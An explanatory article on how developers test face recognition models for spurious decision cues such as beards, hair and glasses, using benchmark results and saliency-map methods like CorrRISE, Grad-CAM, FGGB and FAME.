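# How developers inspect face recognition models for reasonable decision criteria before deployment

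## How a face recognition model decides, and what makes a cue reasonable

Face recognition software compares images of faces to determine whether they show the same person. People use it to unlock phones, border agencies to check travellers against passport photographs, and police forces to search image collections. Most current systems use a neural network trained on many labelled photographs, and developers do not specify which parts of a face it should compare. Developers who inspect a model before release want to know how often it errs. They also want to know which image features its matches depend on, because a model can do well on a test set for reasons that will not hold in public use.

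Facial hair is a well-controlled example. In *Goldilocks Test Sets for Face Verification*, Wu, Tian and colleagues (2024) tested fifteen models on Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a standard benchmark of web photographs in which a model must tell whether two pictures show the same person. The models averaged 99.79% accuracy. The researchers then tested them on Hadrian, a set of 6,000 pairs they had assembled from police mugshots. Half the pairs show the same man once clean-shaven and once with a full beard, and the other half show two different men with full beards. Average accuracy fell to 92.62%, so the error rate was about 35 times as high.

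The models scored about 99.8% when Wu and colleagues drew 6,000 pairs from the same mugshot collection without regard to facial hair, so the use of mugshots does not explain the lower accuracy on Hadrian. Ageing does not explain it either, since the two photographs of each man were taken no more than five years apart. Hadrian is hard by design, so the 92.62% score does not predict accuracy at an airport gate, but it isolates a weakness that results on LFW had not shown.

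Reports from deployed systems provide weaker evidence for the same point. MIT Technology Review's *Uber’s Facial Recognition Is Locking Indian Drivers Out of Their Accounts* (2022) covers a survey of 150 Uber drivers, who must send the app a selfie for comparison with the photograph on file. Almost half had lost access to their accounts, temporarily or permanently, after a problem with the selfie, and many suspected that a haircut, a shaved head or a change of beard was the cause. According to the Pulitzer Center's *How I Investigated the Impact of Facial Recognition on Uber Drivers* (2023), the reporter found respondents through unions and by approaching drivers in person, so the figure is not a rate for drivers in general. Uber replied that its tool can handle changes in hair and that at least two people check each flagged mismatch. In a 2021 case covered by The News Minute's *Hyderabad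 driver says Uber app locked him out after shaving head*, the driver blamed his shaved head and the company blamed breaches of its guidelines, but the lockout alone does not show who was right.

### From photograph to score

Software first searches the image for a face and returns its position. The Congressional Research Service's *Facial Recognition Technology*, a briefing for the US Congress, lists detection, feature extraction and comparison as the operations that most systems share. Between detection and feature extraction, software usually aligns the face by rotating and scaling the picture so that the eyes, nose and mouth land in roughly the same places every time, then cuts out a square. *The Good, the Better, and the Best* (Dias, Pinto and colleagues, 2026) uses a common size for that square, 112 by 112 pixels.

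The crop limits what a model can rely on by removing most of the background, but it leaves a good deal of hair. *The Gender Gap in Face Recognition Accuracy Is a Hairy Problem* (2022) measured how much of the cropped image hair takes up, which was far more for women on average. It also found that baldness, facial hair and the fullness of a hairstyle all shift similarity scores, both for mated pairs (two images of one person) and for non-mated pairs (images of two people).

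The network then converts the crop, 12,544 pixels with three colour values each, into a much shorter list of numbers, often 512. The National Academies' *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024), a study by the US science academies, calls this list a template; engineers also call it an embedding. A comparator takes two templates, one from the enrolled photograph (the reference image) and one from the new photograph (the probe image), and returns a similarity score. Usually the score is the cosine of the angle between the templates *a* and *b*:

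cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + a₅₁₂b₅₁₂) / (|a| |b|)

The similarity score runs from −1 to 1, and two identical templates score 1. The National Academies observe that comparison code is usually quite simple. This matters for inspection because the formula treats all 512 numbers in a template alike. If the network has encoded a beard in those numbers, no later step removes it.

Finally, the system declares a match if the score is above a fixed threshold. Any threshold produces two kinds of error. The false match rate (FMR) is the share of non-mated pairs that the system wrongly accepts, and the false non-match rate (FNMR) is the share of mated pairs that it wrongly rejects. Raising the threshold lowers the FMR and raises the FNMR. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US measurement agency, publishes both rates for commercial algorithms, and Biometric Update's *Iris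 ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* gives an example from more than 350 entries. At an FMR of one in a million, the algorithm ranked 112th on border photographs had an FNMR of 0.0108, which means it wrongly rejected about one in 93 mated pairs. The error rate doesn't show why it rejected them. The National Academies list changes in appearance and loss of detail among the usual causes, and a developer would treat a model that fails on blurred images differently from one that fails when someone has had a haircut.

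### One pair or a whole gallery

The steps above describe one-to-one verification, the kind of check that unlocks a phone. In one-to-many search, or identification, the system compares a probe image with every reference image in a database, called the gallery, and ranks the results. Such a search generally has one setting for how many top matches to return and another for the minimum score a face needs to be listed, as Britain's National Physical Laboratory explains in its report on a system from the firm Idemia (NPL, 2025).

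Even a low false match rate (FMR) can produce many false candidates when the gallery is large. With an FMR of 1 in 100,000 and a gallery of one million people, a search returns an average of 1,000,000 × 0.00001 = 10 false candidates. NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* gives the chance of at least one as 1 − (1 − FMR)^N for a gallery of N people, which is more than 99.99% in this case. This binomial formula assumes that a search consists of N separate comparisons. NIST cautions that a significant minority of search algorithms work differently, and that for some of these, gallery size does not affect the false positive rate.

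A cue that strangers share causes more false matches in a gallery search than in a single comparison. *Beard Segmentation and Recognition Bias* (2023) sorted image pairs by how much facial hair they showed and found that the false match rate at a fixed threshold differed between categories by a factor of nearly 10 for African-American men and nearly 25 for white men. Suppose that 200,000 of the million people in a gallery have full beards, and that a bearded man's probe image has a 1 in 10,000 chance of falsely matching each of them and a 1 in 100,000 chance of falsely matching each of the others. He can expect 28 false candidates, 20 with full beards and 8 without, compared with 10 if the lower rate applied to everyone.

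Both tasks differ from estimating a person's age, sex or expression, which puts a face in a category that millions of people share. A recognition model should ignore a smile. The National Academies left such estimation out of their study because it is not normally considered face recognition. Developers can still use it to inspect a recognition model, by training a small model, called an attribute classifier, to predict a trait such as a beard or an age group from the recognition model's templates.

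### Three tests for a cue

A cue is any feature of the image that changes the model's score. It is reasonable if it helps identify the person, stays stable over time and across cameras, and works for every group of people the system will serve. A spurious cue correlates with identity in the training data but does not reliably indicate it in use.

Developers who want to rank facial features by permanence can use the judgement of forensic examiners, who compare photographs for the courts, but they have rather little measurement to go on. OSAC's *Physical Stability of Facial Features of Adults*, a proposed standard from the US body that coordinates forensic standards, assesses how stable facial features are. The assessments rest mainly on the consensus of practitioners, with limited scientific literature behind them. OSAC's *Validation of the “Physical Stability of Facial Features of Adults”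 document* (2020) recorded the lack of a literature review as a research gap. The standard is now archived, and NIST's registry entry, *OSAC 2020-S-0002 Physical Stability of Facial Features of Adults*, lists ANSI/ASTM E3149-26, a feature list for comparing facial images, as its replacement.

Most of the difficulty shows up when one tries the definition on actual features.

Eye shape is close to an ideal cue because it differs between people, stays fairly steady through adult life, and is present in everyone. It does depend on the picture, since a squint changes the outline. OSAC describes a neutral expression with the eyes open normally as the usual standard for controlled photographs. Eye shape can also work less well for some groups because of how the model was trained. A model that saw few faces from some population during training may distinguish their eyes only coarsely, and so confuse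 strangers in that group more often than in others. Because a cue's reliability depends on both the feature and the model, developers have to measure whether it works for everyone.

A scar identifies a person well and usually lasts for years, so a model can reasonably use it as supporting evidence. The model should not require a scar to match, because the scar may be newer than the reference image or too small to show up. If a 112-pixel crop spans about 16 centimetres, each pixel covers about 1.4 millimetres, and a short scar takes up only two or three pixels.

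A beard is neither permanent nor distinctive, since its owner can shave it off and many other people have one. *Beard Segmentation and Recognition Bias* reports that the more two images differ in the amount of facial hair, the lower their similarity score, whether or not they show the same man. How much this matters depends on the use. A workplace turnstile that renews its reference image every morning could rely on beards for months without anyone noticing a problem, but a passport photograph has to work for years, and its holder's beard may change in that time.

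Glasses are harder to defend as a cue because anyone can put on a similar pair, although people who need them tend to wear them in every picture. They can also be included in categories that sound safe. Dias and colleagues sort facial attributes by region, and their group for the area around the eyes, which they treat as relatively stable, includes the labels "eyeglasses" and "no eyewear".

Make-up can change within a day. It can make two photographs of one woman less alike and photographs of two women more alike, which would cause more false non-matches and more false matches. *Gendered Differences in Face Recognition Accuracy* (2021) attributes the accuracy gap between the sexes to hairstyle, make-up and face shape. On all three of its datasets, the widely used ArcFace model scored women's mated pairs lower than men's and their non-mated pairs higher. This pattern fits make-up, though hair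 could also produce it.

Skin tone is fairly stable over time but carries little information about identity. It may help distinguish two people of different complexions but not two of the same complexion, so a model that relies on it will tend to confuse people within a group. The network also receives skin tone only as brightness, which depends on lighting and exposure too. Wu and colleagues built a second test set, Eclipse, from hard cases of this type, pairing a bright and a dark photograph of the same person, or photographs of two different people with the same exposure. Their fifteen models averaged 82.81% on it.

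The hairline is a borderline cue. It is more stable than a haircut, but OSAC lists hair loss among the changes that happen over time, and a fringe or headscarf covers the hairline completely. It is a fair supporting cue for most adults when the photos were taken two years apart, but a poor one for many men when the gap is fifteen years.

Background is not a reasonable cue, but it can still predict identity in a dataset where all the pictures of one person come from one event. Hadrian's mugshots share a uniform grey background, so a model's score on them would not show whether it relies on backgrounds.

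### Why training data offers shortcuts

Several of these unsafe cues are hard to catch because they are informative. When a developer tests on photographs much like the training photographs, using these cues raises the model's accuracy.

Training gives the network no reason to avoid them. It receives a photograph and has to assign it to one of thousands of labelled people, and a loss function measures how badly it did. Dias and colleagues use a common one called CosFace. For a photograph of person *y* the loss is

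−log [ e^(s(cos θ_y − m)) / ( e^(s(cos θ_y − m)) + Σ e^(s cos θ_j) ) ]

where θ_y is the angle between the template and a learned reference direction for person *y*, and the sum runs over the angles θ_j to everyone else. The margin *m* (0.35 in their experiments) demands a clear lead over the other people, and *s* (64) is a scale factor. The loss falls as the template moves towards its own person and away from the rest. Noses and haircuts do not appear in the formula. Any regularity in the pixels that goes with a name will lower the loss, and when a spurious cue does so, the model has learned a shortcut.

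The usual training sets consist of pictures scraped from the web, which are full of such regularities. An actor photographed mostly during one television series, for example, will have the same haircut in hundreds of pictures. Dias and colleagues suspect that hair varies little within one person's pictures in common face datasets. Full beards rarely appear in existing training sets, according to Wu and colleagues, so the sets include few men both with and without one.

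The choice of training data measurably affects accuracy, but the standard benchmark, LFW, does not show it. Wu and colleagues trained ArcFace on three datasets, MS1MV2, WebFace4M and Glint360K. The three versions scored nearly the same on LFW, at 99.80%, 99.77% and 99.82%. On Hadrian, the Glint360K version scored 95.68%, while the MS1MV2 and WebFace4M versions scored 91.72% and 91.78%. The comparison does not show which property of Glint360K helped, but a developer who tested only on LFW would have had little basis for choosing among the three.

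Dias and colleagues measured how much such regularities reveal about identity. They used MAAD-Face, a large dataset in which each image has a person's identity and a set of yes-or-no labels, and kept 19 labels in five groups: hair, the area around the eyes, mouth, nose, and accessories. They then trained linear classifiers (support vector machines) to judge, from the labels alone, whether two images showed the same person. They trained on 1.2 million pairs and tested on a separate 300,000, with equal numbers of mated (same-person) and non-mated (different-person) pairs, so guessing would score 50%. The classifier scored 85.31% with all the labels and 79.81% with only the eight hair labels, such as "bangs", "gray hair" and "receding hairline".

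Dias and colleagues specify that the test pairs were separate from the training pairs, which is a weaker check than testing on people who were absent from the training data. Hair's lead over the other groups is also modest. Accessories reached 75.07% with only two labels, hats and earrings, while hair had four times as many. Some of the accuracy may come from labels that indicate sex, since earrings and lipstick easily separate men from women and pairs of strangers often contain one of each. The full set of labels picked the right person out of the whole dataset on the first guess only 4.65% of the time, against 0.02% by chance. Labels this coarse cannot explain the accuracy of a modern model, but they do show how much a network could gain from using hair.

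### Present in a template, used in a decision

The experiment with labels did not use a face recognition network, so it cannot show what any network relies on. Examining a real network's templates is not enough either, because an attribute classifier may detect beards from the templates perfectly even when beards have almost no effect on which faces the network matches.

A trait can be easy to detect in a template and still have little effect on the cosine score. Suppose every template has length 1, so that the score is the sum of 512 products, and suppose one of the 512 numbers is 0.05 for every bearded face and −0.05 for every clean-shaven one. A classifier that looks at that number alone is always right. In the score, the number adds 0.0025 when both images show a beard and subtracts 0.0025 when only one does, a difference of 0.005. If the threshold is, say, 0.30, that changes the decision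 only for pairs that already score very close to 0.30. If the number were 0.5 and −0.5 instead, the classifier would be exactly as accurate, but the difference in score would be 0.5, enough to turn a clear match into a rejection. Real networks spread a trait over many numbers, and the same reasoning applies to the direction in template space along which the trait varies.

A trait may also affect the score even though a linear classifier fails to detect it, because the network encodes it nonlinearly. But a lower score does not prove that the network uses the trait as a cue. A new beard may lower a man's score because the network encodes beards, or because the beard covers a jaw that the network would otherwise have compared. Both cause the same false non-match but need different fixes.

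In a second experiment, Dias and colleagues tested more directly whether networks use a group of attributes by training them to discard it. They used gradient reversal, which attaches an attribute classifier to the template during training and pushes the network to make that classifier fail. Their baseline network, trained to predict the labels for eyes, mouth and nose alongside identity, averaged 84.66% over five face verification tests. Suppressing accessories as well raised the average to 84.74%, while suppressing hair lowered it to 84.04%. The researchers conclude that the model relies on hair-related information and may have learned a shortcut.

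The drop is only 0.62 percentage points, however. It is largest on pairs of children's photographs, where accuracy fell from 80.50% to 78.35%, and on one of the other tests accuracy rose slightly. Suppressing hair information also produces a different network from the one being inspected. The result suggests that hair information helped accuracy on these benchmarks, but it is only indirect evidence about any particular model that a company is about to ship. To find out whether that model uses hair, a developer has to change the hair in the image, or the part of the template that encodes it, and measure how much the score changes.

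## Saliency maps of a face comparison

A saliency map colours each region of a photograph by its estimated influence on the model's output, usually from blue for little influence to red for a lot. It can help developers who don't yet know which features to suspect, whereas a developer who tests the model by editing the hair in a photograph must already suspect that it relies on hair.

Researchers designed most saliency methods for image classifiers, which give each of a fixed set of categories a number, such as a probability for "horse". The map shows which pixels raise that number. A face recognition model comparing two new faces outputs only a similarity score for the pair, without using the reference directions it learned for people in its training data. The map of one photograph therefore depends on the other. A man's nose may raise his score against an old picture of himself but lower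 it against a picture of his neighbour.

A comparison also needs two kinds of map. When a system accepts a pair, the developer wants a similarity map, which shows what looked alike. This map is little help when the system rejects a traveller at a border gate, because the developer then needs a dissimilarity map, which shows what looked different. A full set for one pair has four maps, two for each photograph.

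### Pairs and triplets

*Towards Visual Saliency Explanations of Face Verification* (Lu, Xu and Ebrahimi, 2023) defines an explanation for a single pair of face images. If the model classifies the pair as a match, the saliency maps should show which regions the model treats as similar, and if it classifies the pair as a non-match, which regions it treats as dissimilar. *Towards A Comprehensive Visual Saliency Explanation Framework for AI-based Face Recognition Systems* (Lu, Xu and Ebrahimi, 2024) extends this to gallery searches by mapping the similarity between the probe image and each of the top five results.

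An older definition, from Williford and colleagues (2020), uses three photographs: the probe, a "mate" showing the same person and a "non-mate" showing someone else. The map highlights the regions of the probe that make it both most like the mate and least like the non-mate. In *Explanation of Face Recognition via Saliency Maps*, Lu and Ebrahimi (2023) object that the regions most like the mate may not be the regions least like the non-mate. They add that a real system compares each pair's similarity with the threshold independently, so the third photograph does not affect the decision.

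The difference matters when a developer is looking for shortcuts. If a probe, a mate and a non-mate all wear the same style of glasses, the glasses don't help to separate the mate from the non-mate. A triplet map would therefore tend to leave them out, even if they account for much of the score in both pairs. A map of only the probe and the non-mate could show the glasses.

Triplets are still useful for explaining why a search ranked one candidate above another. Lu and Ebrahimi form two pairs from the three photographs, make saliency maps for each pair separately, and weight the maps by the difference between the two pairs' scores.

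Dissimilarity maps are harder to judge under either definition. In *FAME*, Zhang and Günther (2026) point out that a person can hardly tell which regions of two strangers' faces should look most different, so they focus their analysis on similarity maps.

### Hiding parts of the face

The simplest way to make a map is to cover part of a photograph and see what happens to the score. RISE (Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation), a method for classifiers, does this with many random masks and adds the masks together, giving each a weight equal to the output it produced. Lu and Ebrahimi adapted it to faces by using the similarity score as the weight. The value of the map at pixel *p* is

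H(p) = s₁M₁(p) + s₂M₂(p) + … + s_N M_N(p)

where M_k(p) is 1 if mask *k* leaves the pixel visible and 0 if it hides it, with values in between at soft edges. The score s_k comes from comparing the masked photograph with the other photograph, which stays uncovered.

CorrRISE, the method that Lu, Xu and Ebrahimi introduced with their pair-based definition, replaces the weighted sum with a correlation. For each pixel it measures how closely the pixel's visibility goes with the score across all the masks:

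r(p) = Σ (M_k(p) − M̄(p)) (s_k − s̄) / √[ Σ (M_k(p) − M̄(p))² × Σ (s_k − s̄)² ]

M̄(p) is the pixel's average visibility and s̄ is the average score. A positive r means the score tends to be higher when the pixel is visible, so the pixel goes into the similarity map, while pixels with a negative r go into the dissimilarity map.

In an invented example with six masks, the masked photograph scores 0.62, 0.58, 0.60, 0.41, 0.39 and 0.40 against the other photograph, an average of 0.50. A pixel near the eyes is visible under the first three masks and hidden under the last three. The correlation between its visibility and the score is about 0.99, so the map colours it deep red. Another pixel, in a corner of the background, happens to be visible under masks 1, 3 and 5. Its correlation is about 0.36, even though it has no effect on the model.

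Using more masks reduces these chance correlations. An irrelevant pixel's correlation varies around zero with a standard deviation of roughly 1/√(N − 1), where N is the number of masks. This is 0.45 for six masks, 0.045 for 500 and 0.03 for 1,000. A face crop has 12,544 pixels, so a few patches of faint colour will appear by chance even with 1,000 masks.

The same six scores also show the advantage of the correlation over the older sum. The pixel near the eyes gets 0.62 + 0.58 + 0.60 = 1.80, and a pixel visible only under the last three masks gets 1.20. A pixel that no mask hid gets 3.00, the highest value, although the experiment gives no information about it. Dividing each sum by the number of masks under which the pixel was visible would solve that problem and give 0.60, 0.40 and 0.50. But these values are all positive, so they have no natural boundary between similarity and dissimilarity,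 whereas the correlation has one at zero.

CorrRISE masks one photograph at a time because masking both would distort the scores. Lu and colleagues found that a model can match two unrelated faces when both are masked, presumably because the masks look alike.

The user has to choose the number, size and filling of the patches. The 2023 version uses 500 masks by default, each with ten patches of 30 by 30 pixels filled with random values. The 2024 version uses 1,000 masks and black patches. Lu and colleagues compared settings by removing the pixels that a map ranked highest and tracking how fast the model's accuracy fell, so a lower score indicates a better map. On LFW, similarity maps scored 24.76 with 100 masks, 23.58 with 500, 23.37 with 1,000 and 23.35 with 1,500, a small gain beyond 500. Patch size probably limits the maps more, since CorrRISE blurs anything much smaller than a patch,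 and 30 pixels is over a quarter of the width of the crop.

CorrRISE is much weaker at showing dissimilarity. Two photographs of one man might score 0.70, and covering his eyes can lower that a lot. But no mask will much lower the score of two strangers, which might already be 0.05, so there is little variation in the scores to correlate with the masks.

Lu and colleagues propose a partial remedy. For each mask they also build a composite image, which keeps the first face only in the places that the patches would have hidden and fills in the rest from the second face. If the two faces differ in those places, the composite looks less like the second face and scores lower against it. They then replace the score s_k in the correlation with

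s_k + λ × (score of the composite against the second face), where λ = (s − 1)/(s + 1)

and *s* is the score of the two intact photographs. The weight λ is about −0.82 when s is 0.10 and −0.18 when s is 0.70, so the composite counts most for pairs that look least alike. On LFW the deletion score of the dissimilarity maps improved from 79.64 to 63.65. Two methods that use gradients scored 48.06 and 44.99 on the same test.

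The published examples of CorrRISE maps mostly show high similarity around the eyes, nose and mouth. In one gallery search, however, the maps of the fourth and fifth results highlight the person's glasses, and in another, the map of the top result highlights the nose and beard. An inspector would look for spurious cues in places like these, but two hand-picked searches don't show how often a model relies on such cues.

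### Tracing the score back through the weights

A developer who has the model's weights can make a saliency map without covering any part of the image. Standard software can compute the gradient of the score, which is the rate at which the score changes when a pixel changes slightly. A single backward pass, from the score back through the layers of the network, gives the gradient for every pixel.

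Grad-CAM, probably the best-known method of this kind, stops the backward pass at the last convolutional layer. The output of that layer is a small grid, 7 by 7 in the face networks that Zhang and Günther examined, with many channels that each respond to some visual pattern. Grad-CAM averages the gradient over the grid to get one weight per channel, then adds up the channels:

α_k = (1/49) Σ ∂y/∂A_k(i, j)

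map(i, j) = max(0, Σ α_k A_k(i, j))

In these formulas, A_k(i, j) is the value of channel *k* in one grid cell, and *y* is the output to explain. The first sum runs over the 49 cells and the second over the channels. Software then stretches the 7-by-7 map to the size of the photograph, so each cell covers 16 by 16 pixels. To use the method on faces, Lu and colleagues replaced the class output *y* with the similarity score. Taking the maximum with zero discards everything that lowers the score, so the standard version makes no dissimilarity map.

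The adapted version did poorly, with a deletion score of 50.00 on LFW against 23.37 for CorrRISE. Zhang and Günther trace part of the problem to the averaging step, which suits classifiers that already average over the grid before their final layer. Face networks keep the 49 cells separate, so the same channel can raise the score in one cell and lower it in another. If its gradient is +1 at an eye and −1 at the chin, averaging cancels out the channel's contribution. A variant that keeps a separate weight for each cell did better than ordinary Grad-CAM on every face dataset that Zhang and Günther tried.

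Layer-wise relevance propagation also works backwards from the output, but it divides the output up instead of differentiating it. As Lu and Ebrahimi describe it, the method redistributes the prediction from layer to layer until each pixel has a relevance score. In its basic form, unit *i* receives from the units *j* in the layer above

R_i = Σ_j [ a_i w_ij / Σ_h a_h w_hj ] R_j

where *a* stands for a unit's activation and *w* for the weight of a connection. A unit with a relevance of 0.06 that got two thirds of its input from one unit and one third from another passes 0.04 to one and 0.02 to the other. Apart from the network's constant terms, the total stays the same on the way down, so the pixels share out the quantity that the calculation started from. For a face comparison, one could start from the products that add up to the cosine score. The rule becomes unstable when the denominator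 is close to zero, and users have to choose among modified versions. Lu and colleagues, Huber and colleagues, and Zhang and Günther all leave the method out of their comparisons, so their results give no basis for ranking it on faces.

Huber, Luu and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Explainable Face Verification based on Similarity Score Argument Backpropagation*, follow the gradient all the way to the pixels and bring in the decision threshold. When templates *a* and *b* have length 1, the N products a_n b_n that make up the cosine score have to average at least t/N to reach a threshold *t*. For a threshold of 0.30 and 512 numbers, that is about 0.0006. Their method, xSSAB, treats each product above this value as an argument for a match and each product below it as an argument against, and makes a map for each group:

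map₊ = average over the three colours of | ∂(Σ a_n b_n over the products for a match) / ∂I |

map₋ = the same for the products against a match

Here *I* is the photograph that produced template *a*, and *b* stays fixed. The final picture is map₊ minus map₋, blurred to reduce speckle.

A product of 0.0002 counts against the match, even though it raises the score. Moving the threshold changes the map even when the network and photographs stay the same, so a developer who compares two models at different thresholds will see differences unrelated to the cues the models use. If a pixel strongly affects both groups, its effects can cancel out in the subtraction and make it look unimportant.

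Raw gradients have another weakness, which Lu, Xu and Ebrahimi (2024), in *Explainable Face Verification via Feature-Guided Gradient Backpropagation*, set out to correct. Gradients can fluctuate sharply or vanish on the way back through a deep network, and a number in the template that matters a great deal to the score may then barely show in the map. Their method, FGGB, computes a separate gradient map for each number in the template, scales all these maps to the same overall size, and only then combines them:

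S = Σ ( |G_n| / ‖G_n‖ ) × ( a_n b_n − t/N ), with G_n = ∂a_n/∂I

Positive values of *S* form the similarity map and negative values the dissimilarity map. After the scaling, a template number's contribution to the score determines its weight in the map. The drawback is that a number that hardly responds to any pixel gets as strong a gradient map as one that responds to many.

FGGB does well on pairs that the model rejects. The FGGB paper reports a deletion score on LFW of 44.03 for its dissimilarity maps, compared with 49.72 for xSSAB and 81.36 for CorrRISE (lower is better). For similarity maps, FGGB beats CorrRISE by 0.33 points on LFW in the FGGB paper, but CorrRISE beats FGGB by 2.30 points in the 2024 CorrRISE paper. The same three researchers wrote both papers, and differences this small are not a good reason to choose one method over the other.

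### Changing the photograph step by step

A gradient describes only very small changes to the photograph as it stands. FAME (Feature Activation Map Explanation) takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. Zhang and Günther built it from an adversarial attack, a technique for altering an image so that a network misjudges it. Starting from the original photograph *x*, the method repeats

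x̄ ← x̄ − η ∇L / max|∇L|

where *L* is the quantity to reduce and η is the step size. For a similarity map, *L* is the similarity score *s*, so the procedure alters the photograph in whatever way lowers the score fastest. For a dissimilarity map, *L* is 1 − s, and the procedure raises the score. The map is the total change |x̄ − x|, converted to grey and blurred. By default there are 500 steps of 1/255, so in each step the most sensitive pixel value changes by one level on the usual 255-level scale and the others by less.

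FAME needs no decision threshold, which removes one arbitrary choice. The gradient of 1 − *s* is the gradient of *s* with its sign reversed, and the map ignores signs, so the similarity and dissimilarity maps are identical after one step. They differ after that only because later steps start from different altered photographs. A developer who cuts the number of steps to save time should check that the two maps still differ. In the example images that Zhang and Günther show, the maps stabilize between roughly 75 and 200 steps.

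Blur also limits the detail a map can show. Zhang and Günther use a standard deviation of 7.7 pixels, which is about 11 millimetres on a face if the 112-pixel crop spans 16 centimetres. A spectacle frame is much thinner than that, so a FAME map made with this setting can't separate the frame from the eyelid beside it.

Zhang and Günther also used FAME to check an assumption behind Grad-CAM, which stretches a 7-by-7 grid over the photograph. This makes sense only if each cell reflects the pixels beneath it. For one cell at a time, they altered the photograph to bring the cell's activations towards zero, then looked at which pixels had changed. In a face network with 34 layers, each cell depended mostly on the pixels beneath it. In networks with 50 and 101 layers, cells in the top row depended on pixels in the middle of the face.

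Red over the hairline in a stretched Grad-CAM map could therefore come from the nose. A developer might spend weeks removing a hair shortcut that the model doesn't have, or approve a model that does rely on hair because the map shows that reliance somewhere else. The evidence is limited to pictures of individual examples and doesn't measure how far the cells reach on average, so it doesn't show how often Grad-CAM misplaces a cue. It is still reason to doubt the locations that Grad-CAM highlights in a deep face network. Methods that go back to the pixels avoid this particular problem.

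### Access, cost and settings

CorrRISE only requires submitting photographs and reading the scores, so a customer or outside auditor can use it on a commercial product, provided the product returns the actual score and not just "match" or "no match". The gradient methods and FAME need the model's weights. Lu and colleagues call FGGB "model-agnostic", meaning that it works with different network designs, but it still has to compute gradients inside the network.

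| Method | Access | Computation for one pair | Seconds per pair | Main settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CorrRISE | Scores | 500 to 1,000 masked copies of each photograph | 10.6 | Number, size and filling of patches |
| Grad-CAM | Weights | One backward pass to the last grid | 0.5 | Layer, averaging of weights |
| xSSAB | Weights | One forward and one backward pass per photograph | 0.24 | Threshold, blur |
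| FGGB | Weights | One gradient map for each number in the template | 13.7 | Threshold |
| FAME | Weights | 500 gradient steps | 3.0 | Steps, step size, blur |

The times for CorrRISE, Grad-CAM, FGGB and FAME come from Zhang and Günther, who ran each method on 700 pairs, one pair at a time. The time for xSSAB comes from Huber and colleagues, who used different hardware. They also measured about 12 seconds for xFace, a masking method that needs 2,260 passes through the network per pair. FGGB's inventors describe it as efficient, which is hard to reconcile with its place in the table. However, Zhang and Günther timed their own reconstruction of FGGB, and processing many pairs in parallel would shorten all the times.

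CorrRISE takes about ten seconds per pair, which hardly matters for one disputed match. At the speeds in the table, 10,000 pairs would take about 29 hours with CorrRISE, about 8 hours with FAME and about 40 minutes with xSSAB.

Some methods build the explanation into the model. Xu, Lu and Ebrahimi (2023), in *Discriminative Deep Feature Visualization for Explainable Face Recognition*, replaced the last layer of a face network and trained the network together with a second one that reconstructs the face. The retrained face network was about as accurate on LFW as the original (99.83% against 99.78%). But the maps explain the retrained network, so they are useful to a company that plans to release that network and much less useful for inspecting one that already exists. The xCos module also has to be trained for the model it explains. When Huber and colleagues attached an xCos module trained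 for one model to another, the error rate rose to about 25% at the threshold where false matches and false non-matches are equally common.

### From single maps to a pattern in the model

A single map that highlights the beard in red may be a fluke, and nobody can form a reliable overall impression by looking through 10,000 maps. Developers therefore need a way to combine the maps.

Sarridis, Koutlis and colleagues (2024), in *FaceX*, average maps by facial region. They built their method for attribute classifiers, here networks that judge a trait such as gender directly from a photograph. Software first divides each face into regions such as hair, nose, upper lip, eyeglasses and hat, 19 in all. For photograph *i* and region *r*, the method adds up the map values inside the region and divides by the region's area in pixels:

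IoR(i, r) = Σ G_i(p) M_ir(p) / Σ M_ir(p)

G_i is a saliency map scaled from 0 to 1, and M_ir is 1 inside the region and 0 outside. The method then averages only over the photographs in which the region appears, so that photographs of bareheaded people, who make up most of the test set, do not lower the score for hats.

Dividing each region's total saliency by its area keeps hair from ranking highest merely because it covers many pixels, but it can also hide a large region's influence. If the hair covers 4,000 pixels with values that add up to 800, and the glasses cover 300 pixels with values that add up to 150, the hair averages 0.2 per pixel and the glasses 0.5. Yet the map assigns more than five times as much total influence to the hair, so both the total and the average are worth checking.

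To test the method, Sarridis and colleagues trained classifiers on photographs in which a chosen attribute went with gender or age 99% of the time, then checked how high the method ranked the corresponding region. The average rank across twelve such classifiers was 2.25. For lipstick, a lip region ranked first for both gender and age. When glasses went with gender, the eyeglasses region ranked only sixth, behind areas such as the eyes, eyebrows and nose. The researchers suggest that the classifier relied on areas near or behind the glasses, possibly because it had few training examples with glasses. The method's Grad-CAM maps may also have put the influence in the wrong place. The researchers acknowledge that a network trained on such data may not rely only on the planted cue, so a low rank does not always mean the map is wrong.

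When two attributes correlated with the target, the higher-ranked of the two regions had an average rank of 1.25 and the other 6.67. Sarridis and colleagues explain this by the network's tendency to use whichever attribute is easier to learn. An inspector who stops after finding one shortcut may therefore miss another much further down the list.

Comparing two models on the same photographs can be more informative than a single ranking. Sarridis and colleagues compared two gender classifiers this way. One was trained on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs in which many attributes correlate with gender, and the other on the more balanced FairFace. Among the regions linked to those attributes, the lips ranked first for the CelebA model and 13th for the FairFace model. Both models were tested on the same faces, so the anatomy of those faces can't explain the difference.

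To use region averages on a face recognition model, a developer would replace the classifier's maps with pair maps and analyze mated and non-mated pairs separately. The developer could usefully separate errors from correct decisions too, since glasses may have little influence on most comparisons but a large influence on the false matches. Sarridis and colleagues did not test face recognition models, so a developer would first have to try the procedure on a model with a known fault.

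Sarridis and colleagues suggest enlarging test photographs to about 512 by 512 pixels to get finer Grad-CAM maps. This works for networks that accept any image size. A face network that keeps the cells of its final grid separate normally expects a fixed number of cells, so the developer has to keep the original image size.

Averages can also hide a rare strategy. If the glasses score 0.9 in 5% of pairs and 0.1 in the rest, their average is 0.14, which is too low to raise concern. Clustering can reveal those pairs by grouping similar maps. One well-known method, spectral relevance analysis, introduced by Lapuschkin and colleagues (2019), shrinks the maps to a common size, links each map to the ones most like it, and looks for groups with many links inside and few to the outside. A person then examines the photographs in each group. This approach suits face crops because alignment puts the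 eyes and mouth in roughly the same place every time, so a similar pattern in two maps usually covers the same parts of the face.

For example, a developer might cluster the similarity maps of 2,000 false matches and find a group of 140 with strong colour along the jaw. If most of the photographs in that group show bearded men, beards may be contributing to the errors. The developer would still need to check how common beards are in the other false matches. Sarridis and colleagues object that clustering leaves the user with several explanations and no single summary. This is a drawback for someone who wants to rank facial regions, but less so for someone looking for a fault that affects one pair in twenty.

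### The right place and the wrong feature

Even an accurate map shows only where the model is sensitive. If the map highlights the lips, the model could be responding to lipstick, the shape of the mouth or a smile, and these differ a great deal as evidence of identity. Sarridis and colleagues make the same point about a gender classifier trained to rely on blond hair. Region averages can single out the hair, but they don't show that its colour matters.

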